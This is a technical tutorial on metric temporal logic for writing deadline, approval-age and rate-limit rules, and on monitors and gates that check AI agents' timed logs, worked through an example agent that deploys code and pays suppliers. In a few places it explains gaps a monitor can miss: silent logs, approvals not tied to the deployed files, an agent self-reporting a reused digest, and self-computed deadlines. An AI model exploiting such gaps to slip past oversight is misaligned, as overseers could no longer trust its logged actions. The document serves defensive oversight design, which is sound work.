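# Deadlines and rate limits in metric temporal logic, and their use on AI agents

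## Timed logs, window operators and monitors

Metric temporal logic (MTL) is a formal language for rules about when events happen relative to one another. It extends temporal logic, which computer scientists use to specify how programs should behave, with operators for notions such as "before", "since" and "until". MTL puts a time interval on each operator, so a rule can require an approval at least a day before a deployment, or a repair within five minutes of a fault. The logic was developed for real-time systems, where a correct response that comes late is a failure. Like those systems, an AI agent that deploys code or pays invoices produces a list of timed actions, and a program can check that list against the same kind of rule.

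In this example, an agent deploys code and pays suppliers for a small company. Its log contains five entries from two days. The last column gives each entry's time in minutes since midnight at the start of day 1.

| Entry | Event | Clock time | Minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a reviewer approves version 7 | day 1, 09:59 | 599 |
| 2 | the agent deploys version 7 | day 2, 09:01 | 1981 |
| 3 | the agent pays a supplier | day 2, 10:00 | 2040 |
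| 4 | the agent pays a supplier | day 2, 10:50 | 2090 |
| 5 | the agent pays a supplier | day 2, 11:40 | 2140 |

Suppose the company has an approval rule, that an approval must be at least 24 hours old before the agent acts on it, and a spacing rule, that more than an hour must pass between payments. The agent deployed 23 hours and 2 minutes after the approval, 58 minutes too soon, and the payments at 10:50 and 11:40 each came 50 minutes after the one before. A check that looks only at the content of each action would miss these violations, because they depend on the time between entries. The deployed version had an approval dated the previous day, and each payment was an ordinary sum to a known supplier.

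A rule about order, such as "Every deployment comes after an approval", does no better. It is true of this log, and it would still be true if the approval moved to 09:00 on day 2, one minute before the deployment, because the events would come in the same order. *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors* (Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider, 2026) states that the truth of formulas about the past does not depend on timestamps if the formulas have no time intervals. So no formula that uses only "before" and "since" can distinguish a day-old approval from a minute-old one. *Timed Temporal Logics* (Bouyer, Laroussinie and colleagues, 2017) gives another example of a rule that ordinary temporal logic cannot express: a repair must follow any problem within five minutes.

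Researchers in the late 1980s tried several ways of adding numbers to temporal logic. Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell, in *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, credit MTL to Koymans, who introduced it around 1990. Alur and Henzinger (1990), in *Real-Time Logics*, used the name MTL for a version with both past and future operators, in which every timestamp is a natural number. They showed that an algorithm can always decide whether at least one sequence of events satisfies a given formula of this version, though it may need doubly exponential time. No such algorithm exists for most of the earlier proposals, including Koymans's.

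### The window operators

A timed trace is a sequence of events, each with a timestamp that never decreases from one event to the next. The company's log is the timed trace

(approve, 599) (deploy, 1981) (pay, 2040) (pay, 2090) (pay, 2140).

Two events may share a timestamp, so the log can record several payments that an agent makes within one tick of its clock. "Approve" and "pay" are only labels here. Plain MTL has no variables, so it cannot match an approval to its version or a payment to its payee.

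A window operator covers the part of the trace between *a* and *b* time units from the present event. The timestamp of event $i$ is $t_i$, and $i \models p$ means that $p$ is true at event $i$.

| Formula | In words | True at event $i$ when |
|---|---|---|
| once[a,b] p | p held at some event between a and b ago | $\exists j \le i:\ a \le t_i - t_j \le b$ and $j \models p$ |
| historically[a,b] p | p held at every event between a and b ago | $\forall j \le i:$ if $a \le t_i - t_j \le b$ then $j \models p$ |
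| p since[a,b] q | q held between a and b ago, and p has held at every event after that, the present one included | $\exists j \le i:\ a \le t_i - t_j \le b$, $j \models q$, and $k \models p$ for all $k$ with $j < k \le i$ |
| eventually[a,b] p | p will hold at some event between a and b from now | $\exists j \ge i:\ a \le t_j - t_i \le b$ and $j \models p$ |
| p until[a,b] q | q will hold between a and b from now, and p holds at every event from the present one up to that | $\exists j \ge i:\ a \le t_j - t_i \le b$, $j \models q$, and $k \models p$ for all $k$ with $i \le k < j$ |

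The other window operators are defined from since and until. Once[a,b] p is short for "true since[a,b] p", historically[a,b] p is short for "not once[a,b] not p", and eventually[a,b] p is short for "true until[a,b] p". An interval may run to infinity, and a round bracket excludes its endpoint.

The approval rule is now deploy → once[1440,∞) approve, since a day has 1440 minutes. At entry 2, once[1440,∞) approve is true if "approve" is true at an event at least 1440 minutes before entry 2. The only approval is entry 1, which is 1981 − 599 = 1382 minutes earlier, so once[1440,∞) approve is false. Since "deploy" is true at entry 2, the deployment breaks the rule.

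The spacing rule is pay → historically[1,60] not pay. At 10:00 the window runs from 09:00 to 09:59 and contains the deployment but no payment, so the rule holds. At 10:50 the window runs from 09:50 to 10:49 and contains the 10:00 payment, so the rule fails. At 11:40 it fails again because of the 10:50 payment, even though the 11:40 payment is the only one between 11:00 and noon, since the window runs back from the payment itself and not from the clock hour.

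The window starts at 1 because [0,60] would include the present payment, so every payment would break the rule. Starting at 1 also means that the rule doesn't catch two payments in the same minute, because the distance between them is 0.

Some definitions avoid this by leaving out the present event, which logicians call the strict reading. Sources differ on whether to use it. In *Reelay* (2026), a manual-style account of a monitoring tool, "once" includes the current moment, as in the table above. Ho and colleagues use strict operators throughout and require timestamps to increase strictly, so two payments cannot occur in the same minute. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) takes the strict until as basic and derives the non-strict until from it.

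The difference can make a sensible rule useless. Suppose the company wants each approval to cover one deployment, and somebody writes the rule deploy → (not deploy) since[0,10080] approve, meaning that each deployment must follow an approval from the past week with no other deployment in between. Under the strict reading, the rule holds at entry 2 because nothing lies strictly between the approval and the deployment. Under the reading in the table, "not deploy" must also hold at the present event, which is a deployment, so the rule fails at every deployment that is not itself an approval.

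The formula historically[a,b] p is true whenever no event falls in the window, whatever p is. "The server has been healthy for the past hour" is therefore true even of a server that recorded nothing for an hour. This follows from the pointwise semantics used here, in which formulas have a truth value only at recorded events. Bouyer and colleagues contrast this with a continuous semantics, in which formulas have a truth value at every instant.

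### Checking a log, monitoring a run, refusing an action

The same formula can be used for three jobs and behaves differently in each. We can add a receipt rule to the example, pay → eventually[0,30] receipt, which requires a receipt within half an hour after every payment. The log contains no receipts.

An auditor who checks the finished log finds that the payments of 10:00 and 10:50 broke the rule, since later entries show that the half hour after each passed without a receipt. The payment of 11:40 is the last entry, and its window stays open until 12:10, so the log doesn't show whether a receipt arrived in time. Ho and colleagues distinguish three ways to judge a formula on a trace that breaks off. The strong view accepts the formula only if the trace already settles that it is true. The weak view accepts it unless the trace already settles that it is false. The neutral view treats the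 trace as complete, with nothing after the last entry. For the same log and formula, an auditor using the neutral view counts three missing receipts and one using the weak view counts two, so whoever commissions the audit should choose the view beforehand.

A monitor reads the trace one event at a time while the agent runs. In the setting of Ho and colleagues, it should report as soon as every possible continuation of the trace satisfies the formula, or as soon as none can. The deadline for the 10:00 payment passed at 10:30, but the monitor doesn't report the payment until 10:50, when the next event arrives. If the agent had made one payment and then produced no more events, the monitor would never have reported it. Adding regular clock ticks to the log solves this problem.

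Hublet and colleagues describe what such a monitor keeps in memory. Their example is a legal duty to notify a user within 30 days of processing data, which they state as a condition on the past, that processing must not have happened more than 30 days ago with no notification since. The receipt rule has the same form: not((not receipt) since(30,∞) pay). For the since operator, the monitor doesn't need the full log. It stores only the latest timestamp and the time of the earliest payment that has had no receipt after it. At 10:00 both numbers are 2040. At 10:50 the latest timestamp becomes 2090, and the difference of 50 exceeds 30, so the monitor reports a violation.

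Storing only what the current rule needs can cause problems when the rules change during a run. Hublet and colleagues show that the stored state is enough to continue if the legislator shortens the notification period from 30 days to 15. But a monitor for a trivial rule stores nothing, so it can switch to a substantial rule only by going back to the history, which may not have been kept.

A gate is a monitor placed before the action. When the agent proposes to deploy at 09:01, the gate evaluates the approval rule on the log with that deployment added, and blocks the deployment because the rule is false. Blocking an action changes the later log and therefore the later verdicts. For example, a monitor with the spacing rule reports violations at 10:50 and 11:40. A gate with the same rule blocks the 10:50 payment, so at 11:40 the last payment is 100 minutes old and the gate allows the new one.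 Counting a monitor's reports on old logs will therefore overstate how many actions a gate would have blocked, at least for rules of this kind. A gate also cannot enforce the receipt rule directly, because a receipt's failure to arrive is not an action it can block.

### Safety properties

Monitors and gates only ever have a finite log to check, so it matters whether every violation of a rule shows up in a finite log. If every violation does, the rule is a safety property. *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) informally describes a safety property as one requiring that some "bad thing" does not happen. *Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) gives the formal version, in which a property is a set of infinite traces. It is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, that no continuation can extend to a trace in the set.

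The approval rule and the spacing rule are safety properties. Each requires a formula about the past to hold at every event, so if the formula fails at some event, the log up to that event is a bad prefix. "Every payment eventually gets a receipt", with no time limit, is not a safety property, because the receipt may still come however long the company has waited. Amara and colleagues add that a monitor cannot confirm such a rule either, since a later payment may go without its receipt.

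They also give a test that needs only the text of the formula. A monitor can detect every violation if each until without a time limit is under an odd number of negations. "Always p" is short for "not eventually not p", and eventually is a form of until, so the "always" at the front of a rule passes because its until is under one negation. In "always (pay → eventually receipt)", the inner "eventually" is under an even number of negations, so the formula fails. Adding the time limit [0,30] to the inner "eventually" exempts it from the test, and the formula passes.

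A deadline thus turns a requirement that something eventually happen into one whose violation a monitor can detect. Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, traced this to the progress of time. If a payment at 10:00 gets no receipt, the violation becomes detectable only when the clock passes 10:30. In theory, that might never happen, because an infinite trace could have events at 10:10, 10:20, 10:25 and so on, getting ever closer to 10:30 without reaching it, with no receipt and no bad prefix. Ho and colleagues exclude such traces by definition.

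Even where a bad prefix exists, a monitor may report it late. Ho and colleagues give a formula that, adapted to payments, requires payments to stop for good at some point and each payment to be followed by another within three time units. After a single payment, no continuation can satisfy both requirements. But each can still be satisfied separately, and their procedure reports a violation only once the log shows that one of them has been broken, for example when three time units pass without another payment. If the first requirement is replaced with a ban on all payments, the formula has exactly the same meaning, but the procedure reports the first payment at once.

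## Writing deadlines and approval delays

Suppose the company's policy reads "approval must precede deployment by a day". The approval rule used so far requires the approval to be at least 24 hours old. A colleague could equally read the policy to mean that an approval expires after a day, or that it becomes valid after one day and expires after three. Each reading needs a different interval. In the example log, the agent deployed 1382 minutes (just over 23 hours) after the approval, which the second reading allows but the other two do not.

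| Reading | Formula | When the approval of day 1, 09:59 allows a deployment | Deployment on day 2, 09:01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of 24 hours | deploy → once[1440,∞) approve | from day 2, 09:59, without end | breaks the rule, 58 minutes too early |
| Maximum age of 24 hours | deploy → once[0,1440] approve | from day 1, 09:59 to day 2, 09:59 | keeps the rule, with 58 minutes to spare |
| Age between 24 and 72 hours | deploy → once[1440,4320] approve | from day 2, 09:59 to day 4, 09:59 | breaks the rule, 58 minutes too early |

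With a single approval, the minimum-age and maximum-age rules agree to a deployment only in the exact minute when the approval turns 24 hours old. A programmer who implements a maximum age where the policy meant a minimum therefore allows the deployments that come too early and blocks nearly all the others. (The log keeps whole minutes, so an approval that counts as 1440 minutes old may really be almost a minute short.)

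A minimum age gives people time to find a fault or object before the agent acts. A maximum age ensures that whoever approved the action knew roughly how things stand now. A company that wants both effects needs the 24-to-72-hour window. *Maris* (2025), a system that enforces policies on groups of cooperating AI agents, has a maximum-age rule that lets an agent send outreach messages only if a database query took place within the last 3600 seconds. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) likewise lets a consent count for 24 hours and an authorisation for 8.

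Splitting that window into two conditions, once[1440,∞) approve and once[0,4320] approve, gives a weaker rule, because different approvals can satisfy the two conditions. If a reviewer approved something a month ago and something else ten minutes ago, both conditions hold, although no approval is between 24 and 72 hours old.

A similar problem arises when a reviewer approves twice. Say the reviewer looks at version 7 again at 08:30 on day 2, finds a change and gives a new approval. At 10:00 the window formula is true because the first approval is just over 24 hours old, so the agent may deploy a change that has been public for 90 minutes. If a new approval should restart the wait, the condition has to be (not approve) since[1440,4320] approve, which is true only if the latest approval is between 24 and 72 hours old.

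### The same version, and no revocation

None of these formulas connects the approval to the version the agent deploys. That requires variables, which metric first-order temporal logic (MFOTL) adds to MTL. MFOTL events carry data, as in approve(7) or deploy(7), and a formula can use the same variable in several places. *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models* (2015) applies MFOTL to finite traces of business processes.

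Reviewers also change their minds, so the rule has to take account of revocations. For every version v, a usable rule is

deploy(v) → (not revoke(v)) since[1440,4320] approve(v).

In words, the agent may deploy a version if somebody approved it between 24 and 72 hours ago and nobody has revoked the approval since. Each part of the rule prevents a particular error.

| Part left out | Condition that remains | A log that wrongly passes |
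|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | (not revoke(v)) since[0,4320] approve(v) | approve(7) at minute 599, deploy(7) at 600 |
| Maximum age | (not revoke(v)) since[1440,∞) approve(v) | approve(7) at 599, deploy(7) thirty days later |
| Version | (not revoke) since[1440,4320] approve | approve(7) at 599, deploy(8) at 2100 |
| Revocation | once[1440,4320] approve(v) | approve(7) at 599, revoke(7) at 1200, deploy(7) at 2100 |

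In practice, it is easy to write a rule that doesn't check whether an approval was for the action that followed. Kekatos and colleagues replayed recorded runs of AI agents through a monitor, and their most general rules required only some earlier approval in the same run. One run contains a database search, a read, a confirmation for a deletion, and the deletion. They reduced it to approval(395) followed by destructive(395), where 395 is the run number. The rule holds because an approval with that number came first, and it would still hold if the confirmation had been for a different record.

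Kekatos and colleagues propose that a payment approval should name the exact payee and amount. Otherwise an approval to pay a supplier 200 dollars also covers a payment of 20,000, or a payment to somebody else. They could not test this proposal because the recorded runs lack the necessary data. They list twelve fields that a log should record for each event, including a timestamp, the object of the action, the recipient and an identifier for the approval. With the identifier, a further rule can forbid a second payment under the same approval, even when the payee and amount match.

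A version number may not identify the files the reviewer saw if the agent can rebuild version 7 after the review. The reviewer can instead approve a digest, a short code that a program computes from the files and that changes when the files change. The deployment system should compute the digest that goes into the log, since an agent that reports the digest itself can repeat the approved one even after changing the files.

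People sometimes express revocation with a second once operator, as in "approved between 24 and 72 hours ago, and not revoked in the past 72 hours". This formula wrongly blocks deployments when a reviewer revokes an approval and later restores it. Suppose the reviewer approves version 7 at minute 599, revokes the approval at minute 1200 and approves the version again at minute 1300. Under the since formula, a revocation cancels only earlier approvals, so the second approval allows a deployment from minute 1300 + 1440 = 2740 until minute 1300 + 4320 = 5620, which is two days. Under the double-once formula, the old revocation blocks every deployment up to minute 1200 + 4320 = 5520, so the agent can deploy only in the last 100 minutes of those two days.

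The company may also want to check the order of the operands in its tool, because *Maris* reverses the usual definition in its syntax table, explaining "φ since ψ" as meaning that ψ has held since φ was true. Anyone who follows that explanation would write approve(v) since[1440,4320] (not revoke(v)). Under the usual definition, this formula requires the deployment event to be an approval too, so the rule would block every ordinary deployment.

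### Deadlines for a response

An approval rule concerns the past, so a monitor can settle it at the moment of the deployment. A deadline for a response concerns the future. Suppose the company's servers raise alerts, and an engineer must acknowledge every alert within five minutes:

always (alert → eventually[0,5] ack).

Amara and colleagues define separately when a monitor can detect violations of such a rule and when it can confirm that the rule is satisfied. A formula is violation-monitorable if some monitor reports every violating trace after finitely many events, and reports a violation only when no continuation of the trace can satisfy the formula. It is satisfaction-monitorable if a monitor can do the same for traces that satisfy it. Without its time limit, the alert rule would be neither, for the same reasons as a receipt rule without one.

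With the five-minute limit, the rule is violation-monitorable. If an alert comes at 09:10, the violation is certain once the log reaches 09:16 without an acknowledgement. The rule is still not satisfaction-monitorable, because another alert may always come, but adding a limit to "always" makes it so. If the agent works in eight-hour sessions, the rule for one session is always[0,480] (alert → eventually[0,5] ack), and a monitor can confirm it once 485 minutes have passed. This version is better for a company that wants a certificate of compliance after each session, not just an absence of complaints.

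The test that Amara and colleagues give for violation-monitorability, which counts the negations around each until without a time limit, is most useful for longer rules, where the trouble is harder to see. Suppose an engineer must acknowledge each alert within five minutes and must eventually close it after that:

always (alert → eventually[0,5] (ack and eventually close)).

To apply the test, we replace "always" and "eventually" with until, and replace "alert → X" with "not (alert and not X)". After cancelling double negations, the rule becomes

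not (true until (alert and not (true until[0,5] (ack and (true until close))))).

| Until | Time limit | Negations around it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the outermost, from "always" | none | 1 | passes, since 1 is odd |
| until[0,5] | 5 minutes | 2 | exempt |
| until close | none | 2 | fails, since 2 is even |

The formula fails because "eventually close" sets no deadline. Suppose an alert comes at minute 1990, an engineer acknowledges it at minute 1993, and nobody ever closes it. This breaks the rule, but a monitor can never report the violation, because at every point in the log somebody could still close the alert. If the company gives the engineer a day to close the alert, "eventually close" becomes eventually[0,1440] close and the formula passes. The violation in this example is then certain once the clock passes minute 3433 (1993 + 1440).

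A monitor can detect some violations of the original formula, such as an alert with no acknowledgement after five minutes. That is enough to make a formula monitorable under a weaker definition, which Amara and colleagues attribute to Grosen and colleagues. This definition requires only that from every point in a trace, some continuation leads to a verdict. If a monitoring tool's documentation describes a rule as "monitorable", it may therefore mean that the tool catches every violation, or only that it might catch one. Anyone relying on the monitor to find forgotten alerts needs the stronger guarantee.

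The test covers only formulas with future operators, so the proof does not extend to rules that combine deadlines with once or since. The test is also stricter than necessary. For example, adding "and (eventually close or not eventually close)" to the five-minute rule makes the formula fail, even though the addition is always true and doesn't change the rule's meaning. Amara and colleagues do not claim that their test finds every monitorable MTL formula. They rely on the form of the formula because they work with real-valued timestamps, for which no algorithm can decide whether an MTL formula is always true.

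Rules about the next event are also exempt. The rule "the event after every alert is an acknowledgement" has no time limit, but an infinite trace always has a next event, so a monitor only has to wait for that event.

### When the log goes silent

As with the missing receipts, a monitor reports a missed acknowledgement only when the next event arrives. The monitors that Amara and colleagues define also wait for the next event, which always comes in the infinite traces they consider.

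A real log can stop. If an agent's crash caused the alert, the log may have no further events, and the monitor then reports nothing. This matters because a crash is one of the cases in which somebody most needs to answer the alert.

Clock ticks, which are events that carry only a timestamp, fix this. With a tick every minute, the monitor reports at 09:16 that the 09:10 alert went unanswered, and with a tick every ten minutes, starting on the hour, it reports this at 09:20. The report comes at most one tick period after the deadline, so the company can choose the period based on the delay it can tolerate. The ticks should come from a timer outside the agent, because a timer inside the agent's process stops when the process does.

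Ticks also affect other rules, since formulas have truth values at every recorded event and a tick is now one of those events.

- "Not revoke" is true at a tick, so (not revoke(v)) since[1440,4320] approve(v) keeps its meaning.
- "Healthy" is false at a tick that carries no other label, so historically[0,60] healthy becomes false whenever the past hour contains a tick. The formula has to become historically[0,60] (healthy or tick).
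- "The event after every alert is an acknowledgement" fails if a tick happens to come between the two.

A company that adds ticks to an existing log therefore has to reread its rules, especially those that require something to be true at every event.

With ticks in place, a rule can fail because a component sends nothing. Suppose the component sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat. The rule tick → once[0,10] heartbeat fails when ten time units pass without one. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of limit in an experiment where a roadside computer decides whether to change a traffic light for an approaching emergency vehicle. Every two seconds, attestation software produces new evidence of whether anyone has tampered with the computer's files. After ten seconds without new evidence, the system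 treats the source as unresponsive.

### Deadlines that depend on data

The same experiment has a deadline that MTL cannot express. The computer must decide before the vehicle reaches the junction, so the time available is the vehicle's distance divided by its speed. This is 10.8 seconds at 150 metres and 50 km/h, and 0.65 seconds at 20 metres and 110 km/h. Intervals in MTL and MFOTL, such as [0,5], can only have fixed numbers as bounds. TPTL, a more expressive logic that Amara and colleagues also study, can store the time of an event and later measure the time elapsed since then, but it too can compare that elapsed time only with fixed numbers.

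If there are only a few possible deadlines, the company can write a formula for each one, for example five minutes for critical alerts and an hour for minor ones. This doesn't work when the deadline can take any value. Nikou and colleagues instead compute the deadline outside the formula. When the vehicle makes its request, a program adds the available time to the request time and records the resulting deadline in the request event. The decision event records its own time, and the check compares that time with the deadline.

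The company could do the same for a disk that is filling up. At 09:10 the disk has 30 gigabytes free and the agent is writing 2 gigabytes a minute, so it will be full in 15 minutes, at 09:25 or minute 2005. The server records alert(a, 2005), where a identifies the alert. If each tick also carries its own time as data, the rule for all values of t, a and e is

(tick(t) and ((not ack(a)) since alert(a, e))) → t ≤ e.

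At every tick, no unacknowledged alert may be past its deadline. If nobody has acknowledged the alert by 09:26, the event tick(2006) breaks the rule, because 2006 is greater than 2005. The rule contains only a past operator, so a monitor can evaluate it at once. However, the rule misses an acknowledgement that comes after the deadline but before the next tick. To catch such late acknowledgements, each one can carry its own time, and the monitor can compare that time with the deadline, as Nikou and colleagues do with the decision. The tick rule is still needed, because an alert that everyone ignores never produces an acknowledgement to check.

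When the deadline is stored in the data instead of the formula, the monitor can check whether the response came before the deadline but not whether the deadline was computed correctly. In the traffic-light experiment, a deadline of distance divided by speed is too generous, as Nikou and colleagues acknowledge, because a real controller also needs time to transmit the command and clear the junction. An agent should not compute the deadlines for its own work, because the monitor would not detect one that was too late.

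The times compared should also come from one clock. If the server's clock is two minutes ahead of the clock that stamps the acknowledgements, an engineer who takes six minutes appears to have taken four. Nikou and colleagues measured every delay except the age of the evidence as the difference between two readings of a single clock.

Their experiment is weak evidence that the method catches missed deadlines. They did not run a monitoring engine on the rule, arguing that this would test only how they had encoded it. Also, none of the 50 decisions they measured without extra network traffic was late at any of the distances and speeds they considered. The slowest took 624 milliseconds, and the shortest time available was 655 milliseconds.

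The experiment shows how a deadline interacts with a limit on the age of evidence. Nikou and colleagues required that, when a decision was made, the evidence about the computer's files be no older than the time available for deciding. With new evidence every two seconds, the evidence can already be two seconds old when the request arrives, and 95% of decisions took 0.56 seconds or less, which brings its age to as much as 2.56 seconds for those decisions. A vehicle at 110 km/h covers 78 metres in that time, so it would have to make its request at least that far away. With new evidence every ten seconds, the distance grows to 323 metres. Across 60 combinations of distance, speed and age of evidence, the rule could be met in 46 with the two-second interval and in 24 with the ten-second one, and every failure was due to old evidence.

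The same arithmetic applies to any rule with a maximum age. If somebody renews an approval at regular intervals, the maximum age must be at least the interval plus the time between the renewal check and the action. For example, an agent that queries its database exactly once an hour would sometimes break the 3600-second rule in *Maris*, because a message sent just before the next query completes could rely on a result slightly more than an hour old.

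A maximum age for evidence can also hide missed deadlines. Suppose the evidence was produced before the request, and its maximum age is no longer than the time allowed for the decision. Any late decision then comes after the evidence has expired. Nikou and colleagues' system reports only one reason for each refusal and checks for expired evidence first, so with these settings it would never report a late decision. A longer maximum age makes some late decisions visible. The company could also have its monitor evaluate the two rules separately and report both failures, which would show whether the engineers should renew approvals more often or make decisions faster.

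## Writing limits on how often an action may occur

The spacing rule allows one payment an hour, which is too strict on a day when several invoices arrive. Suppose the company changes it to "at most two payments in any hour". "Any hour" means a sliding window, a stretch of 60 minutes that can begin at any moment. A limit per clock hour would be weaker. It would allow the agent to make four payments within three minutes, at 10:58, 10:59, 11:00 and 11:01, because only two fall in each clock hour.

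In general, a limit of at most k actions in any window of length w means that no k + 1 actions have their first and last less than w apart. If the payments happen at times $p_1 \le p_2 \le p_3 \le \dots$, the limit holds when

$$p_{n+k} - p_n \ge w \quad \text{for every } n.$$

With k = 2 and w = 60, each payment must come at least 60 minutes after the payment two places before it. In the example log, the 11:40 payment comes 100 minutes after the 10:00 payment, so the agent stays within the new limit.

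There are infinitely many windows, but a monitor only has to count, at each payment, the payments made less than w ago, including the present one. This check fails exactly when some window breaks the limit. Suppose some window contains k + 1 payments. A window includes its start but not its end, so the first and last of these payments are less than w apart. At the last one, the monitor counts all k + 1 and reports a violation. Conversely, if the monitor counts k + 1 payments, the window that starts at the earliest of them contains them all and so breaks the limit.

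Payments at 10:00, 10:30 and 11:00 satisfy this limit only because the window excludes one of its endpoints. With times in whole minutes, the look-back interval is [0,59] if the window excludes one endpoint and [0,60] if it includes both. The spacing rule included both, since it required more than an hour between payments.

### Why nested windows miscount

A natural way to describe a violation is "a payment, with a payment in the hour before it, with another payment in the hour before that":

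pay and once[1,59] (pay and once[1,59] pay).

This formula wrongly reports the 11:40 payment in the example log. The payments at 10:00, 10:50 and 11:40 are 50 minutes apart, so no hour contains all three, but the inner "once" measures its hour back from 10:50, not from 11:40. Halving both windows removes this false alarm but makes the formula miss real violations.

| Payments | First to last | Three in an hour? | Nested, windows [1,59] | Nested, windows [1,29] |
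|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00, 10:50, 11:40 | 100 minutes | no | reports | silent |
| 10:00, 10:05, 10:55 | 55 minutes | yes | reports | silent |
| 10:00, 10:20, 10:40 | 40 minutes | yes | reports | reports |

The false alarms get worse as the limit rises. An agent that pays once every 59 minutes would violate the nested version of "at most ten payments in any hour", even though its eleventh payment comes nearly ten hours after its first.

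The lengths of chained time windows add up. *Linear-time Temporal Logic with Event Freezing Functions* (Tonetta, 2017) describes a prototype that can test such reasoning automatically. It proved that if b follows every a within one time unit, and c follows every b within one time unit, then c follows every a within two. It also refuted the claim that two deadlines of three units each give a combined deadline of three.

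Researchers have made similar mistakes. Ho and Madnani (2024), in *When Do You Start Counting?*, give counterexamples to a published formula that was supposed to count events in a window starting later than the present. To express that two failures occur between one and two hours from now, the formula requires every event in the coming hour to be followed within an hour by an event that has two failures in the hour after it. One counterexample, converted to minutes, has failures at 48, 54, 102 and 126 and other events at 0, 36, 42 and 96. Only the failure at minute 102 lies between minutes 60 and 120, but the formula is true at minute 0 because different pairs of failures can meet this requirement for different events in the first hour.

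### Storing a timestamp

The nested formula goes wrong because it forgets the time of the present payment. Timed propositional temporal logic, the TPTL mentioned earlier, avoids this by storing it. If "x." stores the time of the event where the formula stands, and "earlier" means "at some event before this one", the violation is

x. (pay and earlier (pay and earlier (pay and y. (x − y < 60)))).

At 11:40, x is 2140. The only earlier payments were at 10:50 and 10:00, so y is 2040. The difference is 100, so the formula is false and the monitor reports nothing. If the payments had come at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:55, the difference would be 55 and the monitor would report the third one. The formula also detects three payments in the same minute, which the nested version misses because its windows start at 1. Raising the limit adds one "earlier (pay and …)" to the formula for each additional payment,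 but w remains a single number.

Tonetta observes that industry rarely uses stored timestamps of this kind, because people find them less intuitive or lack tools for them. His alternative is an operator that returns the value a quantity had when a condition last held. Applying it twice gives the time of the second-last payment, so the rule becomes

pay → time − (time at the second-last payment) ≥ 60.

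This is the inequality from the start of the section. At the agent's first and second payments, there is no second-last payment, so the operator returns a default value. If that default were 0 and the log started at minute 0, a payment at minute 30 would falsely count as a violation. A default of −60 avoids this.

### Counting by listing cases

If timestamps are whole minutes, plain MTL can express the limit by listing every possible arrangement of payments. At a payment, the monitor looks for two others exactly c and d minutes ago, where 1 ≤ c < d ≤ 59:

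pay and once[c,c] pay and once[d,d] pay.

The violation formula joins these $\binom{59}{2}$ cases with "or". A limit of k and a window of w clock ticks give $\binom{w-1}{k}$ cases.

| Window | Limit | Cases written out | Named conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2 | 1,711 | 180 |
| 60 minutes | 10 | 62,828,356,305 | 660 |
| 3,600 seconds | 2 | 6,474,601 | 10,800 |

The last column comes from naming intermediate results and reusing them. Let A(j,d) mean that at least j of the last d ticks, including the present one, had a payment. A(j,d) holds if A(j,d−1) held at the previous tick, or if there is a payment now and A(j−1,d−1) held at the previous tick. A(0,d) is true, and A(j,0) is false for j ≥ 1. The limit is broken when A(k+1,w) holds, and computing this takes at most (k+1) × w named conditions. This version needs exactly one event per tick, so the events of each minute in the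 log have to be merged and the empty minutes filled. Both versions count ticks with a payment, so two payments in the same tick count as one.

A shorter formula splits the hour into halves. Ho and Madnani recall this construction for counting two events in the future, and the company can reverse it to look back from a payment. A payment breaks the limit if the two earlier payments fit any row of this table.

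| Where the two earlier payments lie | Condition at the present payment |
|---|---|
| both in the last half hour | once[1,29] (pay and once[1,29] pay) |
| one in each half hour | once[1,29] pay and once[30,59] pay |
| both in the half hour before that | once[30,59] (pay and eventually[1,29] pay) |

The "eventually" in the last row starts at least 30 minutes ago and covers at most the next 29 minutes. It never reaches the present, so the monitor doesn't have to wait for later events. In the example log, none of the three conditions is true at 11:40. With payments at 10:00, 10:05 and 10:55, the last condition is true at 10:55.

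### What the theory rules out

Ho and Madnani also write that metric interval temporal logic (MITL), which is MTL without single-point intervals, cannot express "at most k context switches in every M time units". This is compatible with the half-hour formula because the impossibility results allow only whole numbers as interval bounds, so a window one unit long cannot be split. If the unit is an hour, half an hour is not an allowed bound, but if the unit is a minute, 30 is. Ho and Madnani state that MITL can count events in any interval longer than a single point if it has both past and future operators and allows fractions as bounds. The formulas grow, however, and for three events they cut the window into six pieces.

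The choice between pointwise and continuous semantics also changes what a formula can count. Bouyer, Chevalier and Markey proved that TPTL is strictly more expressive than MTL. MTL with only future operators can express "b, and after it c, both within two time units" in continuous semantics but not in pointwise semantics. Even in continuous semantics, it cannot express some other TPTL formulas.

Payments show why. Suppose a formula at 10:00 has to detect two payments in the coming hour, and they come at 10:40 and 10:55. Both fall in the second half hour, and the formula can't look back from 10:55 because it has only future operators. Under continuous semantics, it can say that some moment in the next half hour has a payment exactly 30 minutes after it and another payment in between:

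eventually(0,30) (eventually(0,30) pay and eventually[30,30] pay).

That moment is 10:25, and if the log has no entry then, pointwise semantics has no position at which the formula could be true. A tick every minute would add one. Anyone who copies a counting formula from a paper on continuous time therefore has to check whether it relies on moments without events.

These difficulties are a reason to add a counting operator, which compares the number of matching events in a window with a threshold. According to Ho and Madnani, Hirshfeld and Rabinovich studied two such additions to MITL. The counting modality is true if a condition holds at least k times in the next or previous time unit. The Pnueli modality is true if k conditions, possibly different, hold one after another in that unit. It is named after Amir Pnueli, who first noticed that simple counting properties seemed inexpressible.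 The company could use a Pnueli modality to forbid an agent from adding a supplier, changing that supplier's bank details and paying it, all within an hour.

In continuous semantics, the two modalities are equally expressive, so a logic with counting can also express ordered sequences. Adding them to MITL doesn't raise the worst-case memory needed to decide whether any trace satisfies a formula, which remains exponential in the formula's length. A company can therefore add counting limits without raising this worst-case bound for checking whether its rules contradict each other.

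In *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting*, Madnani, Krishna and Pandya (2015) studied future operators on finite traces under pointwise semantics, which is closer to an agent's log. They showed that plain MTL cannot count events even within the next time unit. Their operator C counts the events in an interval. In their example, an exercise bicycle checks for 90 to 119 heartbeats in the third minute of exercise. A second operator, UT, puts a count inside "until", so it can limit how many events happen before some other event. Each operator can express properties that the other cannot.

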